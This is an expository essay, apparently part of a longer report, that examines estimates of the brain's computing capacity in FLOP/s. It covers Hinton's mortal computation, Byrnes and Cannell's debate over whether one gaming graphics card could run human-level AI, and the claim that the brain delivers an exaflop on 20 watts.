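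Hinton's ratio of billions still overstates how much faster digital copies learn. The copies start from the same weights, so the changes one copy makes depend only on the data it has seen and cannot carry more information than that data. At about six bits a word, the rate Stellar Moments gives, a copy that has read a million new words has taken in about six million bits, so its trillion-bit message to the other copies can contain no more new information than that. The remaining gain comes from reading in parallel, since 10,000 copies can cover 10,000 times as much text in the same period. This agrees with Hinton's own more modest claim that chatbots can learn thousands of times more than any one person. His figure for the efficiency of sharing also varies between talks. The abstract for a June 2025 talk, on the University of Bristol's *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture* page, gives "millions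 of times", and the Queen's lecture seven months later gives billions.

Hinton concludes from this that digital systems are "probably far better at acquiring knowledge" than brains, and that they could soon greatly surpass human intelligence. The abstract of his Cambridge lecture that May, in the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *Geoff Hinton Public Lecture* (2023), ends with the same conclusion.

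The conclusion is strongest for knowledge that is already written down. Hinton also says in the interview that people and language models solve different problems. A brain has about 50,000 connections for every second of its life and must learn as much as it can from each experience. A language model has about a hundredth as many connections and thousands of times more experience, and backpropagation is very good at packing that experience into few connections. Hinton takes this difference as one reason to think that the brain may not use backpropagation. The brain's method may also be better when examples are scarce, in which case "better at acquiring knowledge" would depend on how much data is available.

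### Researchers who want machines to be mortal

Computer scientist Alexander Ororbia and neuroscientist Karl Friston accept Hinton's description of mortal computation but draw the opposite conclusion from it. According to *Soul Computing* (2026), their central thesis is that separating software from hardware is itself a core obstacle to general machine intelligence. On their account, a mortal system keeps its internal conditions within the limits it needs to survive by minimising variational free energy, roughly a measure of how badly its expectations match what it senses. In his contribution to *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026), Ororbia argues that intelligent behaviour depends on the processes by which organisms build and maintain themselves, and that engineers should start from goals such as a system's preservation of its own organisation.

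Ororbia may be right that self-maintenance matters for adaptive behaviour, but that doesn't mean the software must be inseparable from the hardware. A robot with an ordinary processor can monitor its battery, avoid damage and look for a charger, and its owner can still copy its program to another robot. The argument for mortal computation would need an example of adaptive behaviour that a portable program cannot produce.

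*Cognitive Silicon* (2025) proposes making machines mortal on purpose by putting identity keys that nobody can clone in the hardware. Only the key prevents copying, and a digital chip with such a key still has to drive its transistors hard and needs precise manufacturing. The proposal therefore gives up the copying that Hinton values in digital computation without gaining the benefits he hoped for from analog hardware.

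*Computation as Organisation* (2026) makes a more radical argument, challenging even the idea that a physical system "implements" a computation. It argues that, when applied to living things, this idea turns computation into a label that observers attach afterwards, with no clear physical referent. If so, the question of how many FLOP/s a brain performs has no answer even in principle, though one could still ask, as on Piccinini and Bahar's view, how many a computer needs to imitate it.

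### A ceiling and a workload

A chip rated at 10^15 FLOP/s can run a language model and then a spreadsheet. Recalculating a million cells, each the sum of two others, takes a million FLOP, or a billionth of a second at the full rating. Fetching the numbers takes much longer, but the chip's wiring and instructions can bring any number in memory to any arithmetic unit, and each unit can add any two numbers.

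A brain with 10^15 spikes through synapses per second performs something like 10^15 additions per second, but the terms of each addition are fixed. A synapse adds its own strength to the voltage of one particular neuron when one particular axon delivers a spike. It can't be used to add two arbitrary numbers, such as entries in a column of expenses. A person adding up the column has to read the figures, hold them in mind and write down the result, and nearly all of the brain's synaptic events go into processes that the person does not control.

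If one 32-bit multiplication takes five minutes, as in Carlsmith's example, a person doing mental arithmetic performs about 0.003 FLOP/s. That is 3 × 10^17 times less than the estimate from synapses. The lower figure is the brain's speed on a program someone else chose, which is how engineers test chips. The higher figure estimates the arithmetic needed to imitate what the brain already does. A chip's peak rating limits its speed on both the programs it runs now and any others it could run, but no single number limits both for a brain.

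It seems fair to count poor arithmetic against the brain, even though a chip keeps its full rating when a badly written program wastes most of its capacity. Someone can write a better program to use the rest of the chip, but only Carlsmith's ideal programmer could use the brain's unused capacity.

If 10^15 FLOP/s is enough to do what a brain does, a chip with that rating and the right weights could in principle do the brain's work, but it does not follow that a brain could do the chip's work, or that a person at rest has spare FLOP/s available for other computation.

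### Rewired cortex

The best evidence against this picture is that parts of the brain can take on new functions. In people who lose their sight early in life, areas that normally process vision start to respond to touch and sound, and are used in reading Braille. A chip can't grow new connections between its circuits, so in this respect a brain is more adaptable than a chip.

Reassignment of this kind suggests that a patch of cortex has some general ability that different jobs can draw on. This lends a little support to Carlsmith's functional method, which assumes that capacity in the visual cortex is comparable to capacity elsewhere in the brain. But the change takes months or years of learning, and nobody can specify the result. The visual areas take up touch and hearing because those signals reach them and sight no longer does. A chip can switch programs in far less than a second, and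 switch back just as fast with nothing lost. A unit that counts operations per second is therefore a poor match for a capacity that takes so long to redirect.

Written instructions do give people something closer to portable software. Almost any adult can follow a recipe or the method for long division, and can switch from one to the other within seconds. Such instructions control only a few deliberate steps at a time, which is why people carry them out at speeds like 0.003 FLOP/s. The skills they rely on, such as recognising a digit or gripping a knife, are part of the brain's wiring, which written instructions can't transmit.

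### Chips with one model built in

Machines can also be built without separate software. The startup Taalas has made a chip called HC1 whose circuits are fixed at the factory to run a single language model, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. Wright, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *Physical Foundation Models* that it produces about 10,000 tokens (pieces of text about as long as a short word) per second for each user. That is roughly ten times as fast as a graphics chip running the same model, on about a tenth of the power. Another design, the Hardwired-Neurons LPU, encodes the model's weights in the routes of its metal wires. Its designers predict that it would use about a thousandth of the energy that graphics chips use.

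Wright and colleagues want to go further and use a material's natural behaviour for the whole calculation. Their example is a glass tube patterned with tiny variations that bend light, so that a pulse entering at one end comes out as the model's answer. They estimate that a model with 10^12 parameters would fit in a tube a metre long and a millimetre across, and would use about 100 microjoules per run, compared with a joule on digital chips. They describe such devices as purely hypothetical, and warn that their figures for the surrounding electronics are rough guesses that could be wrong by more than a factor of ten.

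The savings come partly from giving up programmability, as in Hinton's trade-off. A rewritable memory cell needs extra circuitry and can take more than ten times the area of a read-only one, and larger distances between parts mean slower signals and more energy. But hard-wired chips are not mortal, because their weights can be copied. The weights of Llama 3.1 8B existed as a file before Taalas made the HC1 chip, and the factory can put them on any number of chips. HC1 has a fixed workload like the brain, but the brain's knowledge is lost when its hardware fails because it learned on a device that has no exact duplicate.

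HC1 is a fixed device, but we can give it a FLOP/s figure because the same model runs on ordinary graphics chips, where we can count the operations. Assuming one multiplication and one addition per parameter for each token, a model with eight billion parameters needs 1.6 × 10^10 FLOP per token, so running it at 10,000 tokens per second takes 1.6 × 10^14 FLOP/s. Users can't use those FLOP/s for other work, such as a spreadsheet. To give a brain a figure in the same way, we would need a program that does what the brain does, and nobody has one.

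### Weights as software

Carlsmith counts trained models as software, along with code written by hand, and notes that some hardware, including neuromorphic chips, complicates the distinction between software and hardware. One might then say that a brain's synaptic strengths are its software, just as a trained network's weights are its software, and that the brain lacks a separate program only because of where it stores them.

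A digital neural network's software is separate from its hardware, because engineers can copy its learned weights to another machine and get the same behaviour. In an interview transcribed by The Singju Post, Hinton said that these weights are not code "in the same sense" as the lines that people write, since they are a trillion numbers that nobody quite understands. But engineers can copy the weights without understanding them, and understanding them would not change the chip's FLOP per second rating.

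Carlsmith asked how many FLOP/s would be enough to match the brain's performance on tasks, given the right software. That question is about a computer, whose weights are separate from its chips even if the brain has no such separation. Hinton's argument about mortal computation therefore doesn't undermine Carlsmith's estimate of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s, though it is an objection to using that estimate to describe the brain as hardware on which a mind runs.

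A brain has separate software only if someone can separate its synaptic strengths from the tissue. On Hinton's account, a list of 10^14 synaptic strengths would not be enough, because each strength works only in combination with the particular neuron around it. The list would also need each neuron's shape, threshold and delays, in as much detail as its behaviour requires. That would amount to the whole brain emulation whose computing requirements Sandberg and Bostrom set out to estimate. Hinton's argument does not rule out such an emulation, which would be a file that any large enough computer could run.

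## Whether a gaming graphics card has as much compute as a brain

Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of AI modelled on the brain's learning algorithms, argued in January 2023 that one gaming PC would probably be enough to run a human-level AI. By "human-level" he meant able to do original science as well as John von Neumann, at human speed. His estimate assumed about three years of work on the AI's efficiency, so the first such AI could need far more compute. He gave a 75% probability that a PC with Nvidia's RTX 4090, rated at about 8.3 × 10^13 FLOP/s, would be enough, and 85% that a high-end gaming PC bought in 2033 could run the AI at a fifth of human speed or faster.

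Most forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus expected a much higher figure. The median of their 108 forecasts was that an AI on a par with humans would need 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s five years after the first such AI appeared, which is the combined rating of about 3,600 of these cards. Byrnes suspected that part of the gap arose because the site's test was easier, and a very large language model might pass it by brute force.

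### From the brain to one card

Byrnes starts with Carlsmith's range of 10^13 to 10^15 spikes through synapses per second and lowers the upper end to 10^14. He thinks 10^14 is a much better guess than 10^15 for the number of synapses, because the larger figure would require every neuron to have as many synapses as the big cells of the cortex. He also thinks the average firing rate is closer to 0.1 spikes per second than to 1.

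Byrnes then allows one FLOP per event, which gives 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s. Carlsmith allows up to 100 FLOPs per event. In one model that Byrnes finds plausible, a dendrite only checks whether all the synapses in any one of its clusters are active, which takes a few logical operations. He also compares a neuron to a transistor. Fully describing a transistor's physics takes dozens of parameters, but someone emulating a digital circuit can treat it as a switch.

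Finally, Byrnes divides his estimate by perhaps 100, because a program could run the brain's algorithm directly instead of simulating the neurons that run it, much as a 6502 chip emulator doesn't simulate the chip's transistors. He says he offers no justification for the 100, and nobody understands the brain's algorithm as well as the emulator's author understands the chip.

With that factor, Byrnes's estimate is 10^11 to 10^12 FLOP/s, which is why he calls 10^14 a very conservative upper bound. Without the factor, the card only just matches the top of his range, which leaves no margin for inefficiency.

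Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, thinks far less compute would be enough. He has said that a superintelligence could probably write a human-equivalent AI for a 286, an Intel chip from 1982, and that he wouldn't be surprised if human programmers eventually managed it on a home computer from 1995, perhaps after a hundred or a thousand years. Byrnes knew of no written argument for these claims, and there is a simple objection to the 286 claim. Video at 320 by 240 pixels and ten frames per second has 768,000 pixels per second. A 286 that executes two million instructions per second has fewer than three for each pixel, and those must also cover all its other processing. It can also address only 16 megabytes of memory.

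### Why the card would wait for memory

Jacob Cannell, who argues that the brain runs close to the physical limits of efficiency, accepted 10^14 spikes through synapses per second as a reasonable middle estimate. But he replied that the card reaches its rating only on dense matrix multiplication, a very different workload from spikes.

The RTX 4090 can fetch about 10^12 bytes per second from its memory chips and perform 8.3 × 10^13 FLOP/s, or 83 FLOP for each byte it fetches. If a weight takes one byte and each use involves a multiplication and an addition, the card must use every weight about 40 times per fetch to keep its arithmetic units busy.

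Matrix multiplication makes this possible by reusing weights. Suppose a program has a 1,000 by 1,000 grid of weights and a thousand sets of inputs. It fetches the million weights once and uses each a thousand times, performing two billion FLOP. With only one set of inputs, it fetches the same million weights for two million FLOP, and the card would run at about 2 × 10^12 FLOP/s, or 2.4% of its rating. Programs that serve many users at once avoid this slowdown by processing their requests together. A single mind with one stream of experience offers fewer chances to group work this way.

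This old problem, known as the von Neumann bottleneck, comes from keeping memory and arithmetic in separate places, and adding more arithmetic units does not remove it. Hennessy (2026) notes in *Computational Challenges on the Road to AGI* that massive parallelism hides the delay in fetching any one number but not the limit on how many numbers arrive per second. A chip can do other work while it waits for a number, but if every task needs new numbers, it soon has nothing to do but wait.

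Sparse connections and infrequent spikes add a further problem. Even among neighbouring neurons in the cortex, no more than about a tenth of the possible connections exist, and each neuron is silent most of the time. A program can handle this sparsity in two ways.

- A dense program keeps a weight for every possible local connection, with zeros for the missing ones, and processes them all at every step. By Cannell's figures, this means 10^15 weights, 100 times per second, or 10^17 FLOP/s. That is a thousand times more arithmetic than there are events, and would take the full rating of 1,200 cards.
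- A sparse program stores only the connections that exist and processes a connection only when a spike arrives. This needs about 10^14 FLOP/s, but each operation needs its own weight from memory, and the results go to neurons scattered across the brain.

The Fudan simulation of 86 billion neurons used a sparse network, so its graphics chips ran at a tiny fraction of their rated speed.

### Storing and reading 10^14 weights

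The sparse program needs the least arithmetic, so the card is most likely to have enough compute for it. The table assumes 10^14 weights of one byte each and one spike per synapse per second.

| Resource | What the model needs | What one RTX 4090 has | Cards needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 10^14 FLOP/s | 8.3 × 10^13 FLOP/s | 1.2 |
| Memory traffic | 10^14 bytes per second | 10^12 bytes per second | 100 |
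| Storage | 100 terabytes | 24 gigabytes | about 4,200 |

Cannell's estimate of 100 cards comes from the second row. The third row is a bigger problem for Byrnes, and it does not depend on how often neurons fire. At his preferred rate of 0.1 spikes per second, the traffic would fit on ten cards, but the weights would still fill 4,200.

If one card had room for all the weights, reading them once would take 10^14 / 10^12 = 100 seconds. A brain uses the average synapse once every one to ten seconds, so the card would run 10 to 100 times slower than the brain. A real gaming PC would have to keep the weights on disks, and reading them once at seven gigabytes per second, a good speed for a solid-state drive, would take about four hours.

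One byte per connection is also optimistic, because a sparse program has to store where each connection leads. Identifying one neuron among 86 billion takes 37 bits, or nearly five bytes. Many connections are local, so ordering the neurons cleverly can shorten these addresses, but the addresses could easily take more space than the weights.

Traversed edges per second (TEPS), the unit that emphasises moving data, deals with part of this problem. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* (2015) describes the benchmark, in which a computer starts from one point in a large random network and follows every link until it has reached all the points it can. The brain can't run this test, so AI Impacts counted each spike through a synapse as one followed link and estimated 0.18 to 6.4 × 10^14 TEPS. If following a link takes at least one byte from memory, an RTX 4090 can reach no more than 10^12 TEPS,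 so it falls short of the brain estimate by a factor of 18 to 640, which its FLOP/s rating doesn't show. TEPS also avoids having to decide how many FLOP a spike is worth. But it doesn't settle whether a spike carries more information than a followed link, and it omits whatever happens inside the cells. The test networks also have about 32 links per point, while AI Impacts gives 3,600 to 6,400 per neuron. Most importantly for Byrnes, the brain estimate is only relevant if the machine has to reproduce the brain's network.

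### Whether an AI needs the brain's synapses

Byrnes denies that a gaming graphics card has as much compute as a brain. He estimated in 2023 that an adult brain stores at most about 10 gigabytes of information, roughly a thousandth of a bit per synapse. A card could hold that much and read it 100 times per second.

He got to 10 gigabytes by comparing the brain with GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, which he guessed would compress to about 100 gigabytes. He also guessed that it stores 100 times more information than any person on the subjects language models cover, such as vocabulary, celebrities and insects. A person's knowledge of those subjects would then take up about one gigabyte. If that is a tenth of what the cortex holds, the whole cortex holds about 10 gigabytes. As a check, he noted that someone would accumulate 10 gigabytes by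 permanently storing 100 bits per second for 25 years, which seemed to him too high if anything.

The brain may need so many synapses for so little information because each synapse both stores and computes. If 1,000 separate calculations use the same fact, the brain may need 1,000 synapses to hold it. The best example is the visual cortex, where hundreds of thousands of small patches each handle a different part of the field of view, and each presumably has to learn for itself how to detect an edge. An image-recognition program can keep one edge detector and apply it everywhere. This saves storage and solves the card's fetching problem, because the program reads the weights once and uses them many times. But Byrnes admits he has no comparably neat explanation for the rest of the cortex.

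He also doubts that thinking requires reading everything one knows. People often miss a resemblance until somebody reminds them of the other thing, which would not happen if their brains compared every new sight with every memory. If most knowledge is unused at any moment, a program could leave most of its weights unread.

Cannell accepts that the brain's information would fit into far less than 10^14 bytes, but says this has nothing to do with the size of an efficient circuit. Compact representations usually take more computation to use. For example, a small neural network can store a three-dimensional scene, but the program must run the whole network to find the colour of a single point. With a large table, the program uses more memory but can look up the colour in a few steps. On this view, fitting a brain into 10 gigabytes would require more arithmetic, so Byrnes's low figures for memory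 and FLOP/s can't both be right.

Byrnes replied that the brain does not seem to get more thinking out of each FLOP than a compact model does. If a thought takes 0.3 seconds and uses a tenth of the cortex, then at 10^14 FLOP/s for the whole cortex it takes 3 × 10^12 FLOP. That is ten times his figure of 3 × 10^11 for running GPT-3 forwards and backwards once. Cannell put the GPT-3 figure at 8 × 10^11 and suggested that the brain might use only 10^13 FLOP/s, in which case a thought would take 3 × 10^11 FLOP. On those figures, a thought and a run of GPT-3 take about the same amount of computation, within a large uncertainty. Equating the two is also a guess, so the comparison can't settle whether the brain's extra synapses save computation.

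Another critic objected that the comparison with GPT-3 assumes its own conclusion, that a 2022 language model already stores everything human-level language ability requires. Byrnes answered that people's advantage over such models is their ability to work out things they don't know, and he attributes this more to a different learning algorithm than to extra stored knowledge. If he is wrong, his estimate of 10 gigabytes could be far too low.

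### The corrections and the later claim

In June 2024 Byrnes corrected two parts of his argument. First, he felt more comfortable with a limit of 100 gigabytes after considering the case of Kim Peek, who reportedly memorised at least 9,000 books nearly word for word. Those books might take up only three gigabytes as compressed text, but Peek also memorised things that are harder to compress, such as phone books. Second, Byrnes had confused how much information a brain has stored with how much it can store. A learning system may need a lot of spare capacity to keep track of many unlikely hypotheses in case evidence builds up for one of them.

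Byrnes kept his probabilities, saying there was already enough slack in his other guesses. For a single card, though, the first correction is substantial. The RTX 4090's memory can hold 10 gigabytes of knowledge but not 100. With 100, the card would have to fetch the rest from the computer's main memory over a much slower link, and the claim would depend on most of that knowledge being dormant. As for the spare capacity, Byrnes has no measurement, but he guesses that fewer than 1% of spikes through synapses are involved in updating the unlikely hypotheses, so a program could usually work from a smaller summary.

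In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), Byrnes keeps the claim and extends it, guessing that one consumer graphics card would be enough even to train a human-level AI from scratch. He expects such an AI to need a new kind of learning algorithm and does not think today's language models will reach human level. In July 2026 he added a note about the pace of progress in language models but did not change the estimate.

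Training is harder to fit on one card. At Byrnes's upper bound of 10^14 FLOP/s, a person's first 20 years come to 6 × 10^22 FLOP, which would take the card 24 years at its full rating. Byrnes says training on one card might take many months, so he needs an algorithm that uses perhaps 20 to 50 times less compute than his upper bound, which relies on much of the factor of 100 that he never justified. In a footnote, he says he expects researchers to use ten or so of Nvidia's H100 data-centre chips. Ten of them have 800 gigabytes of memory, enough for even his revised figure.

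A commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* thinks early versions of such an AI might be 1,000 times less compute-efficient than the human brain, so companies would first run them on large clusters. This fits Byrnes's 2023 claim, which allowed years for improvement, but not his later view that the new kind of AI will need little compute almost from the start. Byrnes had listed a similar possibility. He thought that if his estimate was badly wrong, the most likely reason was that researchers might miss some principle that saves the brain a lot of computation and make up for it with scale.

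Specialists still disagree about how far memory traffic will hold AI back. In The MAD Podcast's *The End of GPU Scaling?* (2026), Tim Dettmers of Carnegie Mellon University argues that moving data constrains progress, while Dan Fu of the University of California, San Diego thinks developers still leave a lot of performance unused.

Nobody has written the program that Byrnes has in mind, so his upper bound rests on the brain as a working example. But the brain has 10^14 synapses as well as 10^14 events per second. It shows that the two together are enough for human-level thought, not that the same rate of arithmetic would be enough with 24 gigabytes of memory. Carlsmith could set this problem aside by assuming adequate memory, but a particular card has a fixed amount, so a claim about it has to take memory into account.

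Suppose a second machine had the same FLOP/s rating as the RTX 4090, but also had 100 terabytes of memory and could fetch one byte for every FLOP. The two machines would take the same time to do a large dense matrix multiplication. But the second machine could add up 10^14 one-byte weights in 1.2 seconds, while the gaming PC, reading the weights from its disks, would take four hours, about 12,000 times as long.

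## The claim that the brain delivers an exaflop on 20 watts

Scientists know how much power the brain uses, about 20 watts, far better than they know how much it computes. To show how efficient the brain is, writers often compare it with a supercomputer of supposedly equal speed. In the best-known version, the brain delivers an exaflop (10^18 FLOP/s) on 20 watts, while a supercomputer needs a million times as much power to do the same.

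### Where the exaflop comes from

That version comes from *Brain-Inspired Computing Can Help Us Create Faster, More Energy-Efficient Devices*, a 2023 blog post for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) by Advait Madhavan, who develops brain-inspired circuits there. Madhavan compared the brain with Frontier, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory that had recently reached an exaflop and drew 20 megawatts. Dividing 20 megawatts by 20 watts gives the factor of a million. The comparison works only if the brain matches Frontier's speed, and the post gives no source for that.

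A reader asked in the comments what "equivalent" to an exaflop meant and how anyone had measured it. Madhavan pointed to an appendix of Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 roadmap for the Future of Humanity Institute, which lists other people's estimates of the brain's computing capacity. He said the estimates were all between 10^15 and 10^18 and called the calculations "back of the envelope". He added that nobody knows whether a spike is worth one bit, or more, or less.

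The estimates in the appendix run from 10^12 to 10^28. The highest treats proteins in the cell's internal scaffolding as bits that switch within nanoseconds. AI Impacts, which reproduces the list, warns that some entries do not look credible.

Two entries give a figure of about 10^18, but neither is good evidence for it. One is a 1996 estimate of 10^15 to 10^18 synaptic operations per second. Its upper end requires 10^11 neurons with 10^4 synapses each, and every neuron firing 1,000 times a second. Lennie's energy calculations rule out an average firing rate anywhere near that high. At one spike per second, the same neurons and synapses give 10^15.

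The other entry multiplies 10^11 neurons by 10^4 compartments by 1,200 FLOP for the Hodgkin-Huxley equations, which gives 1.2 × 10^18. But Izhikevich's 1,200 FLOP covers one millisecond of simulation, not one second, so the total should be 1.2 × 10^21 FLOP per second. Sandberg made the conversion correctly in 2016. The memory figure in the same row is also 10^11 times too high, which suggests that somebody multiplied by the number of neurons twice.

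The roadmap's estimate for simulating spiking neurons in real time is also 10^18 FLOP/s, but that is the computation a particular kind of program would need, not computation the brain performs. Carboncopies, an organisation that promotes brain emulation, had already mentioned an exaflop alongside the brain's 20 watts in about 2018, but as the requirement for a detailed simulation. Madhavan's post attributed the exaflop to the brain itself.

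Earlier popular articles used quite different numbers for the brain and disagreed about whether Japan's K computer was faster. Fischetti, in *Computers versus Brains*, a 2011 article for Scientific American, wrote that the K was four times faster than a brain. The K had reached 8.2 × 10^15 FLOP/s that June, according to Communications of the ACM's *Supercomputing's Exaflop Target*, so his comparison implies about 2 × 10^15 FLOP/s for the brain. Around the same time, TechRadar's *Could technology make your brain redundant* put the brain at 10^17 FLOP/s or more, with some estimates as high as 10^18, and called it much more powerful than the K.

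In *The Human Brain Runs On 20 Watts Of Power*, Spalding (2026) quotes Madhavan's sentence about the exaflop but omits his caveats, and concludes that everyone already owns a computer "far more powerful than any AI out there".

### Krauss's ten terawatts

The physicist Lawrence Krauss had earlier used a similar comparison to argue that thinking machines were a long way off. In *What, Me Worry?* (2015), he estimated that a computer with the human mind's storage and processing capability would need more than 10 terawatts, within a factor of two of all the power humanity uses. He put the brain at 10 watts, which made computers a trillion times less efficient. If efficiency doubled every three years, closing the gap would take 40 doublings, or 120 years.

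Krauss did not say how many operations per second he thought a mind needed. Sandberg worked backwards to find out. The world's computers used an average of about 25 nanojoules per operation, so 10 terawatts would pay for

10^13 watts / (2.5 × 10^-8 joules per operation) = 4 × 10^20 operations per second.

This answer depends on which computers Krauss had in mind. Sandberg noted that more efficient graphics chips, at about a nanojoule per FLOP, would raise the answer to 10^22. He also mentioned a graphics card that needed only 0.04 nanojoules per FLOP, which would raise it to 2.5 × 10^23.

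Even the lowest of these is higher than nearly all published estimates. The only comparably high one Sandberg found was Thagard's protein count. Sandberg also checked the 10^22 figure against speech recognition. By 2015 a graphics chip could transcribe speech fairly well, but on that figure it would have only about 10^-11 of the brain's computing capacity. Speech recognition surely accounts for a larger share of what the brain does than that.

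The brain's energy use is another reason for doubt. If a brain did 4 × 10^20 operations per second on Krauss's 10 watts, each operation would use 2.5 × 10^-20 joules. Erasing eight bits at body temperature takes at least 2.4 × 10^-20 joules. If these were ordinary 8-bit FLOP, the brain would have to be nearly perfectly efficient, with almost no energy left for moving signals.

Sandberg also disputed the forecast, because the energy needed per operation had been halving about every 1.6 years, not every three. The faster rate cuts Krauss's 120 years to about 63. He objected more fundamentally that assuming an operation count and then calculating the energy it requires "will give you any answer you want".

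### Joules per FLOP

Sandberg's complaint applies equally to claims that the brain is efficient. Nobody has measured the brain's energy per FLOP. Writers calculate it by dividing the brain's measured power by an assumed FLOP rate, so if the rate is off by a factor of ten, the result is too.

A current AI server gives something to compare the result with. NVIDIA's *DGX B200 Technical Specifications* (2026) list a peak of 3.6 × 10^16 FLOP/s in 8-bit arithmetic, without credit for skipped zeros, for a machine with eight Blackwell chips and a maximum power of about 14.3 kilowatts. That works out at

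14,300 watts / (3.6 × 10^16 FLOP/s) = 4 × 10^-13 joules per FLOP.

Carlsmith also guesses eight bits of precision for the brain, whereas supercomputer rankings use 64. Heffernan's *Thoughts on Thinking*, a 2026 article on a trading-news site, compares the brain with KAIROS, a supercomputer in Toulouse that tops an efficiency ranking. KAIROS performs 7.3 × 10^10 FLOP per joule at 64 bits, or 1.4 × 10^-11 joules per FLOP.

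| Assumed rate for the brain | Brain's energy per FLOP | Brain against the DGX B200 (8-bit) | Brain against KAIROS (64-bit) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 FLOP/s | 2 × 10^-12 joules | 5 times worse | 7 times better |
| 10^15 FLOP/s | 2 × 10^-14 joules | 20 times better | 680 times better |
| 10^18 FLOP/s | 2 × 10^-17 joules | 20,000 times better | 680,000 times better |

Heffernan concludes that the brain does more computation per watt than computers do at both ends of Carlsmith's range. The conclusion holds against KAIROS, but at the low end it fails against a machine doing 8-bit arithmetic, such as the DGX B200. On 20 watts, the DGX B200 would do 5 × 10^13 FLOP/s, so the brain is more efficient only if it does more than that. This threshold is within both Carlsmith's range and the narrower one that Byrnes gets by counting one FLOP per spike through a synapse.

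Madhavan's ratio also depends on the choice of machine. An exaflop at 8 bits would take 28 of these servers and about 400 kilowatts, as much as 20,000 brains use, rather than a million. Krauss's 4 × 10^20 operations per second would take 160 megawatts instead of 10 terawatts, and 10^15 FLOP/s would take 400 watts, about as much as a gaming graphics card.

These ratios also go out of date quickly. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *The Journey to Frontier* reports that its 2009 supercomputer, Jaguar, delivered 328 million FLOP/s per watt. At that efficiency, an exaflop would have taken about 3 gigawatts, as much power as 150 million brains use. NVIDIA has since described a 100-megawatt site with 40,000 of its newer Rubin chips and a peak of 7 × 10^20 FLOP/s at 8 bits. At that peak, the whole site uses 1.4 × 10^-13 joules per FLOP, which raises the break-even rate to 1.4 × 10^14 FLOP/s.

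Machines run below their peak ratings when they have to wait for memory, as the gaming card did. The DGX B200 can fetch at most 64 terabytes per second from its main memory. If it used each one-byte weight for only one multiplication and one addition before fetching another, it would run at about 1.3 × 10^14 FLOP/s, less than half a percent of its rating. At full power that is 10^-10 joules per FLOP, and the brain would be more efficient in every row of the table. Idle arithmetic units draw less power, so the server's actual energy per FLOP would be somewhat lower. The brain's advantage seems most secure for sparse workloads like its own and least secure for dense matrix multiplication.

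Rating the brain this way is odd, because Carlsmith's figures describe how much arithmetic would be enough to replace a brain. If a programmer found a method that matched the brain with a tenth of the FLOP/s, the usual calculation would show the brain's efficiency falling tenfold, although the brain itself had not changed. Whether evolution made the brain physically efficient is a separate question about the brain's own components.

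### Who and what the energy pays for

Comparisons that avoid operation counts have other problems. In *Could brain-inspired computers run on the same amount of power*, an article from September 2026, Riaz compares the 20-watt brain with the "vast computing infrastructure" that AI can require. But that infrastructure serves many people. In *Condensed energy and channeled brute force*, Powell calculates that a 50-megawatt data centre uses as much power as 2.5 million brains. If it were answering ten million people at once, it would use 5 watts per person, a quarter of a brain's power. We can learn little about a data centre's efficiency from its total power without knowing how many people it serves.

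People also compare the energy used to train a model with the power of a waking brain. Jesse Hoogland points out in a 2022 post on the forum LessWrong that these have different units, since one is an amount of energy and the other is a rate of energy use. A fair comparison would cover the same activity for both, either running or training.

People dispute what corresponds to training in a brain, but suppose it is the first 20 years of life. At 20 watts, a brain uses about 3,500 kilowatt-hours in that time. Training a model for 100 days on a 100-megawatt site would use 240 million kilowatt-hours, about as much as 68,000 brains use in their first 20 years. However, the company can then make any number of copies of the model, whereas every new person needs another 20 years. A commenter on Hoogland's post made a similar point about Go, saying that producing a human champion means training tens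 of thousands of students, nearly all of whom fail, and starting again when the champion gets old. Another commenter objected that Go professionals also cook, file their taxes and watch television, none of which a Go program can do.

The 20 watts covers only the brain, which is about 2% of a person's weight and uses about 20% of the body's energy at rest. Spalding assumes that a person eats 2,700 kilocalories a day, which is about 130 watts. An employer who replaces a worker with a machine no longer has to support the worker's whole body, so 130 watts is the better figure for comparing the worker with the machine.

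Hoogland also counts the sunlight lost in growing people's food. He assumes that the brain delivers 1.1 × 10^16 FLOP/s, and finds that the Fugaku supercomputer uses almost 500 times more energy per FLOP than a person. He then argues that food production wastes 100 to 1,000 times more sunlight than electronics do, which makes the two about equally efficient. The figure of 500 looks wrong. Fugaku performs 4.5 × 10^17 FLOP/s on 30 megawatts and a human body uses 100 watts, which gives a gap of about 7,000, so people would still be 7 to 70 times more efficient after his correction for sunlight. A commenter also thought that counting the gut's energy losses against the brain was no fairer than counting a solar panel's losses against a processor.

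For some purposes the question matters little. Another commenter on the post wrote that if a machine running a human-like algorithm used 10,000 times more power than a brain, the electricity would still cost less than his local minimum wage. Such a machine would draw 200 kilowatts, which would cost $14 an hour at seven cents per kilowatt-hour.

### Energy for a task

Comparing the energy a brain and a computer use on the same task avoids assuming a FLOP/s figure for the brain, but the result depends heavily on the task. Sandberg's example is adding up or sorting a list of a thousand numbers, which takes a person about an hour and a computer microseconds. In that hour, the person's brain uses 20 watt-hours, or 72,000 joules. Even if the DGX B200 took ten microseconds at full power, it would use about 0.14 joules, 500,000 times less.

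Madhavan compared the 20 watts used by a Go grandmaster's brain with the tens of thousands of watts used by Go-playing machines. This comparison favours the brain by a factor of a thousand or more, but it also depends on the program. Within two years of DeepMind's AlphaGo beating the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, a stronger version ran on a single machine.

Mathematics may be a fairer test of thinking. Contestants at the International Mathematical Olympiad have nine hours, over two days, to solve six problems. At 20 watts, a contestant's brain uses 180 watt-hours in that time, or 30 watt-hours per problem. In August 2025 Google reported that the median text prompt to its Gemini apps used 0.24 watt-hours, including the energy for cooling and for idle machines kept in reserve. The contestant's 180 watt-hours is enough energy for 750 such prompts.

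The median prompt is an everyday request, though, while an olympiad problem can require a very long chain of reasoning or many parallel attempts. At full power, the DGX B200 would use 180 watt-hours in 45 seconds, so if it spent all its capacity on one contestant's paper, it would have to finish all six problems in that time to match the brain's energy use. If it worked on a hundred requests at once, it could spend 75 minutes on the paper for the same energy. The brain can't share its power this way, so the comparison depends partly on how busy the data centre is.

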